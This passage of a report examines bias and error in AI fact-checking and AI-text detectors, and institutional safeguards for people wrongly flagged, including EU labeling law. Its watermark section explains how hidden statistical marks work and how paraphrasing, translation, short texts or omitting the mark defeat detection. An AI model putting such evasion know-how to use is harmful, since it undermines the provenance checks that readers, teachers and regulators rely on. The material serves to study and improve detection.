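Adding a gender-swapped copy of every example doubles the training data and slows training. It can also produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man with hot flashes caused by menopause. In fact-checking, a swap inside the claim can change whether it is true. "She was the first woman to lead the party" may be true, but the version about a man can't be. Swapping only the speaker's title avoids this, but it leaves any bias related to what men and women tend to talk about.

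### Averaging verdicts over swapped speakers

Many fact-checking systems only prompt a commercial chatbot, so their operators can't retrain it. They could instead ask it about both versions of the speaker and average its scores:

fair score = (score with male title + score with female title) / 2

Both versions of the speaker now get the same score because the calculation uses the same two numbers whichever title the speaker really has. If the chatbot answers only "true" or "false", the operator can add a version with a neutral title and take a majority vote.

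Chalehchaleh and colleagues didn't test a vote across the three titles, but their data give an idea of how many verdicts it would change. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it would overturn about 7 percent of the verdicts for neutral titles and about 3 percent of those for male or female titles. Voting would also reduce random changes in the verdicts. If a model gives its usual verdict 86 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three will match that verdict about 95 percent of the time.

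This could help honest speakers in particular. Five of the six models that Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested changed their verdicts more often on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points.

Voting requires two or three times as many requests to the model. The operator could instead identify the speaker only by a neutral title, such as "Assembly Member". This keeps the information about the speaker's job and needs only one request, but it loses the benefit of voting.

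Neither option guarantees equal error rates for men and women in practice, because men and women make different claims. If a model wrongly rejects many true statements about child care, and women make more of those statements, women will still get more wrong verdicts. A vote also can't correct an error the model makes under all three titles.

### Watermarks

Watermarking makes the style of a text largely irrelevant to whether a detector flags it. The company that runs a language model adds a hidden statistical signal to everything the model writes, and the detector looks only for that signal. In one common design, it works like this:

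1. Before the model chooses a word, a secret key and the previous word determine a random selection of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of all words. These are the marked words.
2. The program slightly raises the probability of every marked word, and the model chooses as usual.
3. A detector with the same key recreates each selection and counts how many words in the text were marked.

If the text has T words, G of them marked, and g is the share expected by chance, the test is

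z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The top of the formula is the number of marked words minus the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. With T = 200 and g = 0.25, chance would give 50 marked words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 75 marked words has z = 4.1. Unmarked text reaches a z of 4 a few times in 100,000.

A person who writes without the model doesn't know the watermark key, so each word they choose has a one-in-four chance of being marked. The expected z-score is therefore zero for both a language learner's plain sentences and a lawyer's formal ones, and the false positive rate shouldn't depend on who wrote the text. The developer can also calculate that rate in advance, without collecting essays from every group.

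Repetition is an exception because if the same pair of words appears twice, the second appearance is marked whenever the first one is, so it adds no new evidence. Suppose every pair in a 200-word text appeared twice. The test would treat 100 independent observations as 200, and the chance of a z above 4 would rise to about 2 in 1,000. People who use many set phrases would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Developers can prevent this by counting each distinct pair only once.

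Watermarking fails mostly by missing machine-written text. It works only if the company that runs the model cooperates. Basani and Chen point out that it requires access to the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it, so an outside detector can't add a watermark later. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can leave the watermark out, and a propagandist has good reason to. The absence of a watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

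Short texts don't contain enough words for the test. If 37.5 percent of the words are marked, as in the example above, a 20-word post has a z of only about 1.3. Predictable text, such as a contract or a list of dates, may also carry only a weak signal. After "on behalf", for example, the model has to write "of" whether or not that word is marked.

Watermark detection can be uneven across languages for similar reasons. Models split words into different numbers of pieces in different languages, and some languages leave more plausible options for the next piece than others. Translating a text also replaces its marked words. A company that tests its watermark only in English can't assume the test will catch as much machine text in Igbo or Nepali, although the chance of flagging human writing should stay the same.

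Rewording a text weakens the signal too. A result that Ghosal and colleagues review puts a limit on detection after paraphrasing:

share of paraphrases flagged ≤ share of human texts flagged + difference between paraphrases and human text

If the difference is 10 percent and the test almost never flags human writing, it can catch at most about 10 percent of the paraphrases. Ghosal and colleagues also describe evidence that paraphrasing weakens the signal without removing it, so a longer text can make up for the loss. If paraphrasing reduced the share of marked words from 37.5 to 30 percent, the detector would need about 1,200 words instead of 200 to reach a z-score of 4. A newspaper could check a long article this way, but most social media posts would be too short.

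Watermarks also don't help learners who use a chatbot to correct their English, because a watermarked model leaves its signal in the sentences it rewrites.

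## What should be disclosed about a detector, and what protects a person it flags?

None of these remedies prevents every false flag, so what happens to an honest writer depends on how institutions use the score. AFP reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) that many universities have stopped using detectors. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes some of their policies. Yale's teaching center doesn't endorse detection software, Cornell considers it unlikely to offer a workable solution, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided against a campus-wide tool. Davison (2026) reports in *Why universities are turning off the ‘AI polygraph’* that major South African universities are also switching detectors off.

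Two US universities did similar calculations. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) recounts that Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, so the company's stated false positive rate of 1 percent implied about 750 wrong flags. Washington State University, which cancelled its contract in February 2026, estimated almost 1,500 wrong flags among nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. That estimate is a little high even if the 1 percent rate is right, because the rate applies only to assignments that students wrote themselves. According to Token Runner, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

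Switching off a detector doesn't solve the problem the detector was meant to address. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 94 percent of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work, and 12 percent put its text straight into their submissions, up from 3 percent in 2024. Goldbach (2026) argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that universities should instead assess how students develop and defend their work.

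Publishers, by contrast, are moving toward AI detection. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) notes that Penguin Random House openly uses it. Rising submissions give magazine editors a reason to consider it too. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to stop accepting them for a while, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). Its editor doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed colleagues who check the findings. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation".

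A writer who is rejected quietly keeps their reputation but has nothing to contest. NPR also interviewed a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. The ghostwriter says she wrote it all herself. The client says she chose someone else for experience and fit. The ghostwriter now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to look human.

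### Accusations against authors

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of a horror novel and stopped selling it in the UK. The detector Pangram estimated that AI had generated about 78 percent of the text. The author denied using AI and said that an editor had used it to revise an earlier, self-published version, according to *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Friedman points out that readers first raised suspicions by analyzing the prose, and that Hachette acted only after a New York Times article.

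In November, a literary agent dropped a debut novelist after a UK publisher ran the manuscript through the AI detector Pangram. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that the novelist denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book. According to Foster's *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent* (2026), two other detectors had cleared the text. How much that helps her depends on how often those detectors miss AI text, since a stricter detector isn't necessarily wrong when others disagree with it. NPR describes a June 2026 study of four detectors in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate, catching 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text.

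Chakrabarty argues that a score of 100 percent from Pangram makes it very hard to believe that a person wrote the whole text. To investigate one disputed prize-winning story, he tested two stories that its author had written before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram rated both as fully human. This is a sensible check for bias, because a detector that mistook the author's natural style for AI should have flagged the older stories too. The check can't show how much AI contributed to the new story. Chakrabarty wondered whether the author had used Grammarly for line editing, since it now relies on generative AI.

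Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, applies the same reasoning to a whole publication. Pangram flagged none of 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024, but many from 2025 and 2026. Because it made no errors on the 150 older articles, its false positive rate for such writing is probably below 2 percent. Pangram may have trained on those articles, which would make the test too easy. Whitcomb also discusses this objection.

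A strong score from a good detector is real evidence. Pangram claims to flag 0.0041 percent of human texts and miss 0.34 percent of AI texts (Ronacher, 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*). At those rates, if 1 manuscript in 100 were AI-written, more than 99 percent of its flags would be correct. If the false positive rate for a certain kind of novel were 0.1 percent, that share would fall to about 91 percent. Rare errors also add up across many users. The Decoder reports that Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026. If each checked one human-written text a month, the claimed rate would produce about five false flags a month.

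Even a correct flag doesn't show that the ideas in a text came from a machine. Ronacher observes that people who use a chatbot as a writing assistant often get a detector score of 100 percent, even though they don't feel that AI wrote their posts. A publisher that bans all AI text can still act on such a score.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Proposals for standard disclosures about AI systems predate today's chatbots. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining how and why it was made, like the datasheet for an electronic component. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models, listing their intended uses and separate test results for different groups and combinations of groups.

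US federal judges use the Daubert standard to decide whether to admit expert evidence, and one of its factors is the method's known or potential error rate (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). A student accused of cheating has the same reason to ask for a detector's error rate, even though a university hearing isn't a federal trial.

For an AI-text detector, a useful disclosure covers five things:

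- What the score means, and where the threshold is. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* complains that it is unclear what detectors' percentages measure. "78 percent" could be the probability that AI wrote the text, the share of passages that look like AI, or a measure of how heavily AI edited it. Pangram's card for version 3.3 defines a scale of AI assistance from 0 to 1. Scores up to 0.25 mean human, up to 0.5 lightly assisted, up to 0.75 moderately assisted, and above that AI.
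- The false positive rate for each group and genre, with the number of texts. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.001 percent for news articles and 0.07 percent for how-to articles, a 70-fold difference that an average would hide. It gives 0.0 percent for political speeches, which could mean no errors in 300 speeches or in 300,000.
- The source of the test texts. One of the tests on Pangram's card uses held-out examples from the same datasets as the training examples. A school also needs results on texts from sources that are new to the detector.
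- The version and date. Foster first wrote that Pangram's error figures conflicted, then corrected this on December 5, 2026. One error in 24,000 is the figure for Pangram 4, while one in 10,000 is a target that the company has long used for calibration.
- The minimum length. Pangram 3.1 accepted texts of 75 words or more, according to Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*. But the company says its detector works best above a couple of hundred words, so the shortest text it accepts may be too short for the advertised error rate to apply.

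Leading companies now publish much of this. Pangram announced in February 2026 that it would release model cards with its updates. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) likens these cards to nutrition labels. GPTZero's November figures include the version and the sample sizes for learners' essays. Turnitin has also compared native and non-native writers, but its figures date from October 2023, and a student flagged today can't tell whether they still hold.

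A detector's "intended uses," in Mitchell and colleagues' term, matter as much as its error rates. In *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, Reijers (2026) imagines a parent who writes software to detect cheating in their child's class. The parent gives it to the teacher, who then talks openly with the students. Later, the parent uses it to hunt for cheats in unfamiliar schools around the world. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, nobody involved knows the students or can interpret a result in context.

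### What audits and benchmarks can show

An independent audit can show how often a detector errs on texts its maker didn't choose, but only for the version tested. Epoch AI used versions from June 2026 and warned that companies can update detectors without notice. The audit by Jabarian and Imas dates from September 2025, before Pangram 4. Updates can be substantial. Pangram released version 3.3 because its detector had been labeling text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Training a detector to catch more AI text could also make it flag more human text, so each update requires a new test of both error rates.

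Anyone can rerun a public benchmark after a detector is updated, but companies can also train their detectors on it. The benchmark by Basu and colleagues sets a good example by listing how many texts it has for each of 41 subgroups. Readers can see that its results for ninth graders, based on 52 essays, are less reliable than those for white students, based on 4,000. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which has its own detector, but they tested four other detectors and not that one. A stricter arrangement would be for an outside group to test every major version of a detector on unpublished essays.

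Even a small test can rule out a bad detector. The Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71 percent AI-written, and ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 percent. Pangram gave all ten a score of 0. Pangram's result is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such articles would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of the ten.

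### What a highlighted passage can't prove

Many detectors highlight the passages that look machine-written. Friedman describes Pangram reports that label a chapter's first seven paragraphs as human, the next 18 as AI, and the last one as human. An editor can then ask about particular passages, so the writer has a specific claim to answer.

But a highlight shows only where the detector found a pattern. Goldbach contrasts this with plagiarism software, which finds the original passage and its date, so that anyone at a hearing can compare the two texts. AI text usually has no original to find. A list of typical signs is no substitute for an original, because people write that way too. NPR's list includes the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas in groups of three. An explanation can at best show why the detector gave its score, not who wrote the passage.

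Whether a detector highlights a passage can also depend on the text around it. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026), a writer who says he never uses AI reports that Pangram rated a 300-word section of his essay 100 percent AI, with high confidence. When he submitted the entire essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated all of it human, also with high confidence. It also rated the section human when he split it into smaller pieces. One writer's experience doesn't show how often this happens, but it means an accuser could change the verdict by choosing which part to submit.

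A detector that checks more passages has more chances to make an error. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that in 2023 Turnitin acknowledged a false positive rate of 4 percent for single sentences. At that rate, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two highlighted on average. If the errors were independent, 87 percent of such essays would have at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain essays, which would lower that figure, but a few highlighted sentences in an honest essay would still be normal.

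### Who gets an "uncertain" answer?

A detector could also decline to give a verdict on borderline texts. Suppose that a school flags essays that score above 0.8 and calls those between 0.5 and 0.8 uncertain. Each of two groups hands in 900 honest essays and 100 machine-written ones, with the same error rates as in the earlier example of separate thresholds:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
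| Honest, flagged | 2 | 9 |
| Honest, uncertain | 7 | 81 |
| Machine-written, flagged | 70 | 60 |
| Machine-written, uncertain | 20 | 30 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the school would have flagged 99 honest students, and now it flags 11. But an honest student in group B is almost 12 times as likely as one in group A to get an uncertain result. About 74 percent of the uncertain essays in group A are machine-written, compared with 27 percent in group B. If teachers treat "uncertain" as mild suspicion, they will mostly suspect honest students in group B. An uncertain result protects students only if the school treats it as no result.

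Pangram's middle categories don't serve this purpose, because "lightly AI-assisted" is still a finding that the writer used AI. If a teacher bans all AI, a wrong score of 0.4 is enough to get a student who used none into trouble.

### Drafts and recordings

Some companies sell software that records an author's typing and revisions. These records can show that a text grew gradually, but they can't rule out AI use. According to 凤凰网's retelling of a WIRED report, Pangram's chief executive says people can retype a chatbot's text word for word or use a program that fakes the typing. The records also miss honest work, such as voice notes and drafts in other documents.

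Friedman similarly argues that notes and drafts don't show that a writer avoided AI. A writer can give both to a chatbot and ask it to repair the plot, and good notes make the chatbot more useful. In one disputed case, a Canadian publisher dropped a novelist after finding what it considered evidence of AI use in early versions of the book.

Do, by contrast, wants universities to give real weight to drafts, version history and a student's ability to talk through an argument. The disagreement is partly about what such evidence is for. Eleven drafts don't prove that a novelist never used AI, but they are more likely to exist if the novelist did much of the work, so they should count as some evidence of that. Drafts of a short essay may be stronger evidence, because faking a plausible history could take longer than writing the essay. Missing records shouldn't count against anyone who had no reason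 to keep them.

### Protecting the person flagged

Do and the Authors Guild propose similar protections. Do wants a score to justify a closer look but never a verdict, and wants the institution to bear the burden of proof. The Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods, keep track of their tools' accuracy and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. It considers cancelling a contract on the basis of a score alone a material breach. Turnitin itself advises against using its detector to accuse students, according to ABA Journal. A procedure that follows these principles could work like this:

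1. The institution announces in advance that it uses a detector, and for what.
2. It tells the person about a flag before making any decision.
3. It hands over the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the exact text that it submitted. In a case like deBoer's, the writer needs that text to discover that the rest of the essay changes the result.
4. The person can reply, with drafts or in a conversation.
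5. Someone with the authority to dismiss the case reviews all the evidence, and imposes no penalty if the score is all there is.

Washington State's hearings worked as a final safeguard, since the boards cleared students when the only evidence was a detector's score. But those students still had to go through a hearing, so a school should require more than a score before it opens a case.

A serious objection to human review is that reviewers may be unable to tell which flags are correct. The three experts in Stowe and colleagues' study did about as well as chance. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 essays and wrongly flags another 90, and a reviewer then confirms half of each group at random. The school accuses 90 students instead of 180, but half of them are still innocent, and the accusations look better founded because a person has approved them.

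Some people are much better at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. The vote was more accurate than most of the detectors in the study, and it stayed accurate when the researchers paraphrased the machine text to disguise it.

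Reviewers' experience matters, and institutions can test it before relying on the reviewers. The study doesn't show how experienced reviewers would judge essays by language learners, and it used models that are now old. Few schools could assemble five experts for each case. A reviewer should also read the text before seeing the detector's score, or they may just agree with it.

Reviewers can ask a student to explain a source or an unusual argument instead of guessing from style. This tests knowledge that a detector can't measure. Language learners may find it harder to defend an essay aloud than to write it, so these questions can disadvantage the same people that some detectors wrongly flag. More time, or a conversation in the student's first language, would reduce that risk.

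### What EU law requires

Labeling text when a model produces it could make some of this guesswork unnecessary. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required such labels since August 2, 2026. It sets two duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and two for deployers, which use them, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. One duty of each kind concerns text, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*:

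- Providers must add machine-readable marks that make AI-generated content detectable.
- Deployers must tell readers when they publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

These duties apply whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Article 50 in place with one exception. Providers of generative systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. That deadline has just passed, so the duty now covers those systems too. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reports fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover,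 whichever is higher. Companies don't have to label content they published before the rules applied.

A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 describes how to comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. Providers that don't follow it must show that their own marking method is equally good. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years because the technology changes quickly.

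The duty to inform readers doesn't apply to a news site's AI-written article if an editor reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The articles that Iranian operators placed under invented names appeared in outlets with editors, so the duty might not have applied to those outlets. It also does little for teachers, since a school essay isn't a publication on a matter of public interest.

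Machine-readable marks would help teachers more. They have the same strengths and limits as the watermarks described earlier. The Commission's guidelines also make an exception for standard editing. Depending on how providers apply it, this exception could spare some learners who only have their grammar corrected.

Marks would also leave fewer machine-written essays for ordinary detectors to find. Suppose that 300 of a school's 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones. It makes 270 correct flags and 7 wrong ones, so 97 percent are right. If the school first identifies 250 of the machine-written essays by their marks, the detector has 50 left to find. It makes 45 correct flags and the same 7 wrong ones, so only 87 percent are right. The school would catch more cheating overall, but a flag on an unmarked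 essay would be weaker evidence.
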